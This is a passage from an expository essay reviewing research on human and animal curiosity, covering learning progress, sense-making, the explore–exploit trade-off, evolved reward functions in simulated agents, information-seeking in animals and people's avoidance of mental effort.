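Participants who expected no test spent a third of their guesses on the easiest family. Even so, 52 of the 186 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test. Some people evidently set themselves hard tasks unprompted. The group expecting a test spent 37% of their guesses on the random family. This may not show a failure to follow progress, because the instruction to learn about all four families implied that all four could be learned.

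To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each activity a score:

score = a × (recent success rate) + b × (recent progress)

They calculated success over the last 15 guesses on a family, and progress as the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. They found the values of a and b that best predicted each person's choices. Someone with a negative a prefers activities she often gets wrong, and someone with a positive b prefers those she is improving at. For 71% of the people expecting a test and 74% of the others, the score predicted choices better with both terms than with either alone. Among people guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families. People guided mainly by how often they were wrong were more drawn to the random family, and 35% of them mastered all three learnable ones.

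This is good evidence that progress affects what people choose, but weaker evidence that they seek it. The average value of b was barely above zero in both groups, and b varied widely between people, so many must have turned away from families they were improving at. The better results of those who followed progress are also hard to interpret. Anyone who stuck with the hardest learnable family would tend to improve at it, so progress might seem to have attracted them even if it hadn't. Because everyone had to make all 250 guesses, the experiment can't show whether people who had mastered everything would have wanted to carry on.

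A second experiment offers some support. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were learning faster. When they moved, they chose places partly because they expected to make progress there and partly because the places looked new.

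### Wanting things to make sense

A person can be curious when no fact is missing. Chater, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2022) give the example of the letters GNIKAMESNES in *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making*. All the information is there, but the string is meaningless until the reader sees that it is "sensemaking" backwards. They propose that people have a drive to make sense of things, and that curiosity may be a special case of it. On one hypothesis, the brain measures sense by how far it can compress information. Before the insight, the reader must remember eleven letters, but afterwards she need only remember one word and that it is reversed. How the brain might do this is largely unexplored.

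Sense-making gives knowledge another way to breed curiosity, because each new fact must fit with the others. The man in the village might know for years that one of his fields is called Mill Close, and wonder about the name only when he finds that there is no stream to power a mill. Sense-making also helps with a puzzle about theories that say people want only to predict the world accurately. If those theories were right, people should find a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens, and stay there. People who want to keep improving their understanding would leave, because they would soon run out of things to learn there.

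But a good enough explanation may leave nothing more to make sense of, even if it's false. Chater and colleagues use their account to help explain why people believe conspiracy theories. A man who thinks that a secret society runs the world can fit almost any news story into his theory. He may stop looking for a better theory but still spend every evening looking for more evidence for this one.

### What the loop needs

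The loop can't start until people notice a gap in their knowledge, which they can do by trying to remember something. Brooks, Whitehead and Köhler (2023), in *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour*, showed people 52 faces with names, for three seconds each. Participants could later choose to see the name of one of these people or of a stranger. People usually prefer what is new, but those who had just tried and failed to remember a name were more inclined to choose the familiar face. In further experiments, the preference appeared even when people had come up with a name, and was strongest when they were moderately confident of it. Familiarity can therefore lead people to seek more information, though these participants wanted to recover something they had already seen rather than learn more.

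Learners also need to feel that they can succeed. Murayama gives the example of someone who would love to understand general relativity but feels so weak in physics and mathematics that she never starts. She gets no early reward, so her loop never begins. People in her position may also misjudge what they are missing, because they can't feel a subject become more interesting until they study it. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expected to make had no effect on how curious they were, but studies that Murayama cites found that people seek less information as it becomes harder to get. Difficulty may therefore keep her from studying relativity without making her less curious about it.

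Outside rewards can interrupt a loop that is already running. In a 2010 experiment by Murayama and colleagues, people played a game in a brain scanner. A brain area involved in reward was active even when nobody was paying them. After they had earned money for doing well and the payments had ended, this activity stopped. Ten's results suggest that outside goals are not always harmful, since the people expecting a test learned more on average.

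The most direct evidence that explanations end inquiry comes from children. Liquin and Lombrozo's (2020) review, *Explanation-seeking curiosity in childhood*, reports that children who ask why something happens are more likely to ask again if the reply doesn't explain it. An explanation they consider adequate can satisfy them. This alone shows only that they wanted the answer to that question, as the appetite view predicts. But an adult who explains one thing can also make a child less curious about others. After direct teaching, preschool children explore less and discover less for themselves, and they sometimes accept a surprising claim from a reliable adult without checking it. But when a knowledgeable adult asks them a question about a new toy, they play with it for longer and discover more of what it can do.

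## The view that evolution sets curiosity by its costs and returns

A child who spends ten minutes working out what a new toy does could have spent them eating, resting or staying close to an adult, but what she learns may benefit her more, perhaps years later. On one view, all curiosity involves this trade-off. Exploring takes time and energy and is sometimes dangerous, and its benefits are uncertain and often late. If the view is right, natural selection favoured animals that were more curious in situations where exploring had done their ancestors more good than harm. Because this is a claim about what curiosity is for, it is compatible with curiosity being either an appetite that can be satisfied or a loop that reinforces itself. It also predicts when curiosity should be strong and when it should stop.

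### Information with no known use

An animal that sought only useful information would have to know in advance how useful each fact would be. Suppose a young baboon notices a cleft in a cliff. To decide whether a look inside is worth the climb, she would have to estimate the chances that a drought will come, that the cleft holds water, and that she will be thirsty nearby during the drought. She would then have to do the same for leopards, shelter and every other way the cleft might matter. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, call the usefulness of such information computationally intractable when an animal acquires it. They suggest that curiosity is valuable partly because it makes animals learn anyway.

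A taste for sweetness solves a similar problem. An ape that likes ripe fruit gets energy without knowing anything about calories. In the same way, an ape that likes to explore unfamiliar places when it is safe can learn things that would help in a drought, without foreseeing one. Much of this exploration is useless, but the habit can still spread if occasional discoveries outweigh the wasted effort. A useless fact is therefore no evidence that curiosity lacks a function. But almost any idle interest can then be explained as preparation for some unknown future, so the view needs to be tested on its predictions about how much animals explore, and when.

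Most psychologists have rejected the view that animals learn to explore because exploring has led them to food, for reasons that Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The view draws on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that a few bodily needs drive all behaviour, and that animals come to value whatever has accompanied the satisfaction of those needs. But babies explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to associate exploring with food. A signal paired with food loses its appeal once food stops following it, whereas the chance to explore keeps its appeal without food. Under some conditions hungry rats explore a new space before eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. These findings are good evidence that the motive to explore is inborn, but they don't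 show which of its effects natural selection favoured.

### Evolved reward functions

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulated agents to ask what kinds of inborn reward would serve an animal best. A reward function gives each situation a number, and the agent learns by trial and error to reach situations with high numbers. Fitness is separate. It is the researchers' count of how well the agent's whole life went, and it stands in for the number of offspring an animal leaves. They defined the best reward function, r*, like this:

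r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a life lived with reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E averages over all the environments the agent might be born into. If fitness depends on eating, the obvious choice is to reward only eating. The researchers wanted to know whether any other reward function would lead the agent to eat more.

In one experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two randomly chosen corners. When it opened a box that contained food, the food stayed for one time step and then escaped, so the agent had to eat it at once. Each meal added one to its fitness. An open box closed after ten steps on average. In the harder version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000.

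The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. For the harder version, the best one gave the agent 0.5 after a meal if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. It gave a hungry agent −0.01 just after opening a box and −0.05 the rest of the time. Since the agent was nearly always hungry, opening a box usually brought the smallest penalty available. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, learning where they were and how to get from one to the other. When food arrived after step 10,000, it could already eat at almost its full rate. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

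Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents ate less because they didn't stop for the food. Singh and colleagues saw this as a fine balance between playing and eating. A second experiment produced a similar balance. Only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. All the reward functions that outperformed the best eating-only reward penalised thirst. The best penalty for being thirsty while hungry was only 0.04. Under some other reward functions, agents put so much effort into avoiding thirst that they ate too little. If selection works on curiosity in the same way, it should produce a moderate amount.

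These simulations show that rewarding an agent for an action with no immediate use can work better than rewarding it for the useful outcome, because an agent that learns only from the outcome may learn too late. According to later work mentioned in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), short lives and changing environments are conditions in which searching for a better reward function should help. The simulations also suggest what might be inherited and what might be learned. Boxes were worth opening in every environment, so a taste for opening them could be inborn, but their locations varied, so each agent had to learn where they were.

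The agents with the boxes arguably did not evolve curiosity. The researchers tested a list of reward functions without simulating mutation or inheritance, and they decided in advance that rewards could depend on whether a box was open. The winning agent was rewarded for opening boxes whether or not it learned anything, and that reward never fell, whereas a monkey would probably lose interest after enough empty boxes. Natural selection could therefore favour play that never satiates, and something more is needed to explain why curiosity fades once an animal has learned what there is to learn.

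### When trying something new pays

Suppose a forager knows a tree that gives her 5 fruits a day. There is a valley she has never visited. With probability 0.2 it would give her 10 fruits every day, and otherwise it would never give her any. She can visit only one place a day. Her first visit to the valley would give her 2 fruits on average, 3 fewer than the tree would. But if the valley turns out to be good, she can go back every day for the rest of her life.

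Let n be the number of days she has left, including today. If she stays with the tree, she gets 5n fruits. If she tries the valley once and then keeps to whichever place is better, she can expect:

0.2 × 10n + 0.8 × 5(n − 1) = 6n − 4

This is more than 5n only if n is greater than 4.

| Days left | Stay with the tree | Try the valley once, then keep the better place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
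| 5 | 25 | 26 |
| 20 | 100 | 116 |
| 100 | 500 | 596 |

With 20 days left, the trial will probably fail and lose her 5 fruits, but it has a one in five chance of gaining her 100. She should also go at once, because each day she waits leaves one day fewer to enjoy a good valley. If she doesn't know how long she will live, the same rule applies to the number of days she can expect to live. Danger therefore makes exploring less worthwhile even when the valley itself is safe, because it shortens the time she can expect to benefit from a discovery. The calculation also assumes that she can safely go a day without fruit, which a starving forager cannot.

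Biologists call this choice the explore–exploit trade-off. It implies that animals should explore most when they are young and that, other things being equal, long-lived species should explore more than short-lived ones. Kidd and Hayden report that people in experiments are likewise more likely to explore when they face a longer series of choices. They also describe an experiment in which people chose between pictures that paid different amounts. People leaned towards unfamiliar pictures, although a picture's novelty had nothing to do with what it paid. Someone with an inborn taste for novelty would behave this way, since the taste would operate even where it was no use.

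Results about the number of choices left in an experiment may not apply to the number of years left in a life. Natural selection could respond only to how long people's ancestors typically lived, so an old person today might be less curious than her remaining years warrant. And if a forager passes on her knowledge of a valley to her granddaughter, exploring could be worthwhile even on the last day of the forager's life, because the granddaughter could use what she learned. The simple version of the view, in which curiosity falls steadily as death approaches, also fits poorly with the evidence that the momentary wish to know holds steady or rises with age.

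In this example, an observer who sees the forager stop exploring could easily mistake that for satiation. If there are many untried valleys, she should keep trying new ones until she finds a good one or has only four days left. Finding a good valley means she has learned enough, because no valley can give more than 10 fruits, but if she stops because she has run out of time, she may still know nothing about the other valleys. And if the yields change from year to year, even a forager with a good valley should sometimes check the others, so she never learns enough to stop exploring for good.

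### A formula for curiosity

A forager with one valley to visit has an easy decision compared with a person surrounded by thousands of things she could learn about. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, asked which of them a learner should explore first if she wants her knowledge to be as useful as possible. In their model, she will meet some of these things again and will benefit if she knows how to respond. Her knowledge is worth the sum, over all of them, of p × c, where p is the chance that the thing will come up and c is her confidence, meaning the chance that she will respond correctly. Confidence grows with h, the number of times she has met the thing already:

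c = 1 − e^(−γh)

The constant γ is how quickly she can learn about it. Early encounters teach her a lot and later ones less. She should explore whatever would add most to the value of her knowledge, and Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity is roughly a sense of how much that would be:

curiosity ≈ p × γ × e^(−γh)

If p stays the same, curiosity is highest for something entirely new and falls towards zero as a person gets to know it. But p may depend on h, because in many environments people will meet again the things they have met often. A resident of San Francisco is usually more curious about the weather there than about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If she takes a job in Kakamega, its weather becomes interesting to her, because her past is no longer a good guide to what she will need to know.

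Dubey and Griffiths make p proportional to h to represent an environment where familiar things recur. She is then not curious about something she has never met, because she is unlikely to meet it in future, and only a little curious about something she knows well, because she has little left to learn about it. The table shows curiosity in the two environments when γ is 0.5, as a percentage of its highest value in each.

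| Previous encounters | Confidence | Curiosity when anything may come up | Curiosity when familiar things recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 61% | 82% |
| 2 | 63% | 37% | 100% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | 74% |
| 8 | 98% | 2% | 20% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 4% |

The last column shows the inverted U found in the trivia experiments, but its peak is at 63% confidence, while curiosity peaked at around 50% for most of Kang's students. The column before it shows the attraction to novelty that Berlyne saw in rats. In the model, both patterns depend on what learners expect to need. The trivia experiment described earlier supports this explanation, since people's choices shifted when they learned which questions were likely to appear in a test.

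In a second experiment, Dubey and Griffiths gave 209 people three games in which they unlocked boxes by finding the right sequence of arrow keys. The sequences were one key long in the easy game, three in the medium one and six in the hard one. After a brief introduction to each game, players could divide 30 guesses among the games, and then had a chance to win 25 cents on one of them. When all three games were equally likely to be the one that paid, players used about 14 guesses on the medium game and 9 on the hard one. A second group, whose introduction was twice as long, used slightly more guesses on the hard game than on the medium one. A third group knew that the hard game had an 80% chance of being the one that paid, and used about 16 guesses on it. All three groups tended to start with the easy game and move on to harder ones, much as the girl with the bird recordings did.

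Players could win money, as in the trivia experiment, so usefulness may have driven their choices more than curiosity did. Dubey and Griffiths accept this, because they define curiosity as seeking information for any reason. They also offer an explanation for why people are curious about things they will never need. People can only estimate p, and they can get it wrong. If someone a viewer knew committed a murder, she would badly need to know who it was. A detective drama presents the same cues so convincingly that she wants to know who killed a fictional character. Dubey and Griffiths compare such programmes to doughnuts, which appeal to a taste for sugar and fat that evolved when both were scarce. This would be an evolutionary mismatch, in which an adaptation operates in conditions unlike those that shaped it. The explanation is plausible, but they do not test it.

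On this model, curiosity about any one thing nearly disappears with enough exposure. If the list of things to learn about were fixed, curiosity about all of them would eventually fade, and the learner would reach lifetime satiation. In the model, she learns about each thing separately, so knowing one never helps her learn another or brings a new one to her attention. Dubey and Griffiths made that assumption for simplicity and say the analysis can be extended. In Murayama's network of connected facts, by contrast, each early discovery opens new gaps in knowledge. The model therefore explains why people lose interest in a subject they have mastered, but it can't show whether they will run out of subjects to be curious about.

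### Curiosity in other animals

If the later benefits of curiosity outweigh its effort and risk, other animals should have it too, at least those that live long enough and learn well enough to use what they find out. In *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* (Nautilus, 2016), the neurobiologist Sreekanth Chalasani says that a *C. elegans* roundworm on a large patch of its favourite bacteria, surrounded by potential mates, will still leave to look for something else. He thinks this makes sense because food can run out. The worm's behaviour need not involve any wish to know.

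Experiments on whether animals value information for itself mostly use versions of the gamble with an early signal that Kidd and Hayden described in monkeys. Ajuwon and colleagues report that humans, macaques, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer to learn the outcome early, even though they can't change it. Pigeons and starlings keep choosing the informative option even when it brings them a fifth as much food as the alternative, but rats stop choosing it when it greatly reduces their food.

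A bird might want the early signal because it wants to know, or because it enjoys good news. In the second case, the signal for food becomes attractive by association with food, and the bird mostly ignores the signal for no food. This explanation fits pigeons well, since they don't seem to seek out signals that only predict bad outcomes. It fits rats less well, because they prefer the informative option even when no conspicuous signal predicts food. In macaques, dopamine neurons that respond to the value of food and water also respond to the value of information, and the monkeys want information more when they are more uncertain. Ajuwon and colleagues consider macaques the most convincing case of humanlike curiosity.

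A study of starlings by Vasconcelos and colleagues explains the preference by how useful early news would be in the wild. For example, a bird might look for berries in two kinds of bush. At the first kind, it can tell at once whether there is a berry, and extracting the berry takes ten seconds. At the second kind, it must work for ten seconds before finding out, and half of the bushes are empty. The bird can leave empty bushes of the first kind immediately, so if the bushes are close enough together, it gets a berry for every ten seconds of work, however many are empty. At the second kind, it gets a berry every twenty seconds on average. In the laboratory, however, a bird that sees the signal for no food has to wait for the next trial anyway, and it gets less food because of its preference.

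Ajuwon and colleagues present this explanation as an alternative to curiosity, because selection would have favoured the preference as a way to get food. But that is a claim about the preference's function, and a bird that has it might still want to know the outcome. The explanation does undermine any inference from starlings' liking for early news about food to a general interest in the world. Most of these experiments test only news about food that arrives within about fifteen seconds.

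In one study, goldfish learned what the signals meant but showed no preference for the informative option. The researchers argued that the associative learning fish share with birds and mammals may not be enough to produce the preference, and that species that have it may have evolved something more. One negative result in one species of fish is weak evidence for that conclusion. As of 2024, nobody had published comparable results for any invertebrate. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest testing the common cuttlefish, whose ancestors separated from those of vertebrates about 500 million years ago. If cuttlefish also preferred information they couldn't use, the preference probably evolved at least twice. Cuttlefish live for only about two years, so researchers could also track the preference over a whole life and test whether it is stronger in the young, as the explore–exploit argument predicts.

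Macaques also resemble human infants in the kinds of events that hold their attention. Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, showed five male rhesus monkeys a screen with three boxes, each hiding a different coloured shape. The shapes popped out one at a time, every 1.5 seconds, in one of 80 sequences. The monkeys received a drop of water each time, wherever they were looking. For each event, the researchers calculated how surprising it would be to an ideal observer who had seen the sequence so far. After five yellow triangles in a row, for example, a blue circle would be more surprising than another yellow triangle.

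The monkeys were most likely to look away when events were highly predictable or highly surprising. They were also quickest to shift their gaze to moderately surprising events, and all five showed a similar pattern in their reaction times. Human infants also watch longest when events are moderately surprising. The human and macaque lineages separated roughly 25 million years ago, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the common ancestor probably already regulated its attention this way.

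This conclusion depends on how the researchers measured surprise. The pattern held when they calculated surprise from how often each shape had appeared. It disappeared when they calculated surprise from which shape usually followed which and controlled for other factors, such as the distance between boxes. Wu and colleagues note that these monkeys had spent a lot of time on tasks where only the frequencies mattered. The pattern also covers only a few seconds of attention. Like most animals in these experiments, the monkeys lived in captivity, where apes, at least, explore more than they do in the wild.

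### What made human curiosity different

Monkeys look at new shapes, but only humans study subjects such as medieval ploughing. In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", in which they survive by working out how things behave. A hunter who understands where antelope drink can design a trap in an afternoon, while the antelope need many generations to evolve a defence. The psychologist Steven Pinker developed the idea in *The cognitive niche* (2010), arguing that intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together because people can share information, such as how to build the trap, without losing it.

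This account rests mainly on how foragers live. They track, trap, poison and cook a great range of plants and animals, and many know a lot about how these behave. Their use of causal knowledge is well established, but it is a conjecture that natural selection favoured a broad curiosity about causes because it brought food. No other living species has evolved far enough in the same direction to test this. If the conjecture is right, curiosity should have no natural stopping point, since a principle learned from one animal or tool can help with the next. Pinker also suggested that people extend ideas about objects and forces to abstract subjects by analogy, which would explain how a mind that evolved for practical tasks can take an interest in subjects such as algebra.

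Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied in 2011, in *The cultural niche*, that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in the Arctic. People survive there because they copy techniques that accumulated over generations. In their example, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many older people among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears. The survivors were as intelligent as their parents and badly needed these tools, but they went without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived who knew how to make them.

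Copying can even be safer than curiosity. In Henrich's best-known example, women in the Colombian Amazon spend several days scraping, washing and boiling bitter manioc, which contains cyanide. A curious cook who skipped some steps would find that a shorter method removes the bitter taste and makes nobody ill that week, but it could slowly poison her family over years. The case of the Polar Inuit is good evidence that people depend on one another's knowledge, but neither example measures what anyone wanted to know. If the account is right, people should be more curious about what successful neighbours do than about why it works, and should often be satisfied once they can do it too. The reference point in Loewenstein's theory would then be roughly what other people know, and it would rise as a society learned more, even if nobody wanted knowledge for its own sake.

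The two accounts are partly compatible, because a group needs some experimentation to respond to anything new and some copying to avoid rediscovering everything. Boyd and his colleagues accept that people invent things, but they think most progress comes from many small improvements, some of them accidental, that others then select and copy. Their disagreement with Pinker matters for satiation mainly because it concerns how many people need to be curious. If progress depends mostly on copying, a few curious people could supply a whole population with new ideas, and natural selection need not have made everyone else as curious.

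The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that humans divide exploring and exploiting between stages of life. Human children depend on adults for longer than the young of other apes do. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), she proposed that this long dependence gives them time to explore before they have to support themselves. In the valley example, this is like someone bringing the child 5 fruits every day. The child would then lose no food when a trial failed, so she should try everything that is safe. The simulated agents that opened empty boxes for half their lives had a childhood of this kind.

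Part of Gopnik's evidence is that birds and mammals with long childhoods tend to have large brains and flexible behaviour. She also draws on experiments in which young children learn some unusual causal rules better than adults. For example, when a machine lights up only if two particular blocks are on it together, four-year-olds are more likely than adults to work this out from the same demonstrations. But these species may have long childhoods because large brains take longer to grow, and adults may do worse because they have good reason to expect one block to be enough. The association between childhood and exploration is well supported, while the claim that childhood lengthened because exploration was advantageous is harder to test. Her account predicts that curiosity will narrow as people grow up because what they need to do changes, whether or not they feel they have learned enough.

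Gopnik compared explanation to orgasm in an earlier paper. As Liquin and Lombrozo (2021) summarise the comparison in *Motivated to learn*, orgasm motivates people to do what leads to reproduction, and the satisfaction of an explanation motivates them to do what leads to learning about causes. People can pursue sexual pleasure while using contraception, so if the comparison holds, they should also be able to enjoy an explanation that teaches them nothing.

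Liquin and Lombrozo tested this in five studies, using real questions such as why some stars explode. People were more satisfied with an explanation when they thought they had learned something useful from it, but the studies found only tenuous evidence that they were more satisfied when tests showed they had learned more. Earlier research had found that people prefer explanations of psychological findings that contain irrelevant neuroscience, and the belief that they had learned something accounted for this preference too. The pleasure of explanation seems to be a rough guide to learning. This supports Gopnik's idea that the pleasure keeps people inquiring, although it can't show that the pleasure evolved for that purpose.

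Taken literally, the comparison with orgasm predicts that curiosity subsides briefly after each satisfying explanation and then returns. Liquin and Lombrozo found that the more satisfying people considered an explanation, the more curious they were about related questions and, less strongly, about unrelated ones. More satisfying explanations did not leave people less curious about the original question. These are correlations, and people who like a subject may both enjoy the explanation and want to hear more. But the findings fit the view that knowledge increases curiosity better than the view that curiosity is a simple appetite.

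All these accounts assume that people think in order to find things out. In their 2011 paper *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that one kind of thinking, reasoning, evolved instead so that people could persuade others and avoid being fooled by them. By reasoning they meant producing and judging reasons, as opposed to the quick inferences people make without noticing. Their account would explain why people are so good at finding support for what they already believe and so poor at finding objections to it, since a one-sided search is useful for persuading others.

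Part of their evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. About one adult in ten solves it alone, but most small groups solve it when they can discuss it, because people recognise a good argument when someone else makes it.

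The finding that people reason better in discussion is good evidence of what reasoning does well now, but weaker evidence of why it evolved, since a skill that evolved for private problem-solving might also improve when several people check one another's work. The theory that reasoning evolved for persuasion is also not about curiosity itself. A woman may want to know whether a new road will flood and go and look, with nobody to persuade. But the theory does predict when people will stop thinking hard about something. Someone who reasons to persuade needs only enough reasons to satisfy her audience. If nobody disagrees, she may stop almost at once, even if there is much more to learn, and start again when a neighbour objects.

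## The view that most people want only limited knowledge and thought

According to the fourth view of curiosity, most people want some knowledge about most subjects but dislike the thinking it takes to get more. There are also things they would rather not know at all. For example, a woman at a dinner party wonders why the sky is blue. She could read a good explanation on her phone in three minutes. She would like to know, but not enough to concentrate for that long, so she says that somebody ought to look it up and changes the subject.

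On the appetite view, people stop learning because they have had enough, whereas on the view in this section, they often stop while the question is still open because the answer isn't worth the effort to them. The behavior can look the same in both cases, but the difference could show if thinking became easier. A satisfied person would still have no reason to go on, while the woman at the dinner might find out about the sky after all.

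### Avoiding mental effort

Psychologists long assumed that people avoid mental effort as they avoid physical effort. Gordon Allport wrote in 1954 that effort, "except in the area of our most intense interests, is disagreeable". Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) could find no direct test of the assumption, so they ran six experiments, reported in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*. In the first, 43 people drew 500 times from two decks of cards, choosing either deck each time. Each card showed a blue or purple digit. People had to say whether a blue digit was less than five, or whether a purple digit was even. The colour changed after 10% of cards in one deck and 90% in the other, though nobody told them this. Changing rules takes effort, and people drew from the deck with fewer changes 68% of the time.

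Kool and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The participants believed the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they weren't trying to finish early. Fourteen of them had a higher error rate on the easier deck and chose it even more often, 80% of the time, so a dislike of mistakes can't explain the preference. Twelve people said they had never noticed the difference between the decks, but they still chose the easier one 71% of the time.

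Later researchers have found the same preference for the easier option, which someone who didn't care about effort would choose about half the time. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports the preference in a much larger sample, and *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* reports a stronger preference with a different pair of tasks.

| Experiment | People | What made one option harder | Choices of the easier option |
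|---|---|---|---|
| Kool and colleagues, first | 43 | Changing rules more often | 68% |
| Kool and colleagues, second | 24 | Keeping track of more frequent changes of cue | 64% |
| Kool and colleagues, fourth | 16 | Subtraction that needs a carried digit | 73% |
| *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* | 811 | Changing rules more often | 65% |
| *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* | 50 | Judging quantities instead of colours | 87% |

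The preference for easier tasks is consistent but usually moderate. In the subtraction experiment, seven of the 16 people clearly preferred the easier problems and the other nine showed no clear preference. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports that people were close to indifferent when the two options were similar in difficulty, and that some preferred the harder one. The harder option brought no reward in any of these experiments. People learned nothing by drawing from the harder deck, so their reluctance to choose it doesn't show how hard they would think about something they wanted to understand.

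There is also evidence that mental effort feels bad. *The unpleasantness of thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks. All the studies used the same questionnaire, on which people rate how hard a task was and how frustrating they found it. More mental effort went with much more frustration. This was true of people with and without a university education, and in Europe, North America and, somewhat less strongly, Asia.

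This is strong evidence that hard tasks tend to be annoying, but the questionnaire did not measure enjoyment. A chess player who was both stressed and delighted would be recorded only as stressed. People also fail more often at hard tasks, and failure is itself frustrating. Bijleveld has suggested that people take up demanding hobbies such as chess despite the effort, because of what they get from it. If he is right, people regularly choose to think hard even though they find the effort unpleasant.

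### Pain, boredom and electric shocks

*Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* (Vogel, Savelson and colleagues, 2020) tested how much pain people will accept to avoid mental effort. Its 39 volunteers chose between a memory task and painful heat on the forearm, each lasting 20 seconds. In the memory task, people watched a series of items and said whether each one matched the item a certain number of places back. Looking one place back is easy, but looking four places back means holding four items in mind and constantly replacing the oldest. The researchers used five levels of pain, adjusting the heat to each person's sensitivity and the speed of the memory task to each person's ability.

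People chose the heat more often as the memory task got harder. But even when the task was at its hardest, they most often chose it over the most intense heat, which they had rated at about 80 on a 100-point pain scale. They took the heat about 28% of the time.

Vogel and colleagues also estimated how the unpleasantness of the task increased with its difficulty. The best-fitting curve rose with the square of the level, so looking four places back was four times as unpleasant as looking two places back. They caution that the curve might have had a different shape if they had set the levels by how much effort people felt. If the curve is roughly right, easy thinking is mildly unpleasant at most, and only intense concentration is very unpleasant. Most of what people learn in ordinary life doesn't need that much concentration.

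In a more famous set of 11 studies, reported in *Just think* (2014), Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues left participants alone with their thoughts for 6 to 15 minutes and concluded that they typically didn't enjoy it. In one study, students tried several sensations, including a mild electric shock, and then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that would repeat the shock. According to Science News' *People will take pain over being left alone with their thoughts*, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed it at least once, though they had said earlier that they would pay to avoid another shock.

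In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the data and disagreed with nearly all of the argument that people prefer a shock to their own thoughts and so can hardly want more time to think. Participants in the first seven studies rated their enjoyment of just thinking at 5.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, close to the label "somewhat enjoyable". In the shock study, 57% of people never pressed the button, and those who did had enjoyed their thoughts as much as the others. Of the 18 who pressed it, 12 reported pleasant thoughts, for example about friends or the beach. When the researchers asked why they had pressed it, 14 said that they were curious about the shock or interested in it, and four mentioned boredom.

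In *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and were surprised when people didn't enjoy it much even with time to prepare and choose their topics. But later experiments support Fox's interpretation of the shocks. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* reports studies in which between 63% and 89% of people shocked themselves. Prompting people to have unpleasant thoughts made the time less pleasant for them but didn't significantly change how often they pressed the button.

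People's explanations of their own behaviour can be wrong, and these participants had already felt the shock once, so they had little left to find out about it. Still, the experiment is poor evidence that people dislike thinking. It more strongly suggests that people with nothing to do want something to happen, which is diversive curiosity. The participants also had no chance to learn anything, and someone bored after 15 minutes in an empty room might happily have spent that time reading.

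### Why effort might feel bad

In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013), Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues proposed that mental effort feels bad because the mind could be doing something else. A person can do only one or two demanding things at once. A man working out his taxes can't also plan his holiday, so the taxes have an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of his mind. On this theory, the feeling of effort is the brain's estimate of that cost, and it pushes him to switch whenever something else seems more worthwhile. Many psychologists used to think that mental effort used up willpower, much as exercise uses up a muscle's fuel.

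The theory predicts that the same task will feel harder when a better alternative is available. The man should find his tax form harder with his phone beside him than on a long flight with nothing to read. The theory also explains why seeing feels effortless, although the brain works hard to interpret what the eyes take in. Nobody could use that part of the brain to plan a holiday instead, so using it for sight doesn't displace any other task.

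There is some evidence that people weigh effort against its benefits. In the experiment described in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people choosing a film to watch put in little effort when all the films were attractive, and tried harder when most were less appealing and finding a good one mattered more. But we would expect this on any theory in which effort has a downside. A rival explanation is that the brain can process only so much, and Vogel and colleagues mention both as leading theories. The opportunity-cost theory is also hard to test outside the laboratory, because nobody can directly measure what else a person might have been thinking about.

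If the theory is right, someone who finds thinking unpleasant may still want to know a great deal. The woman at the dinner was enjoying the conversation, so she didn't stop to read about the sky. On a long flight, she might have read about it for an hour.

### Choosing not to know

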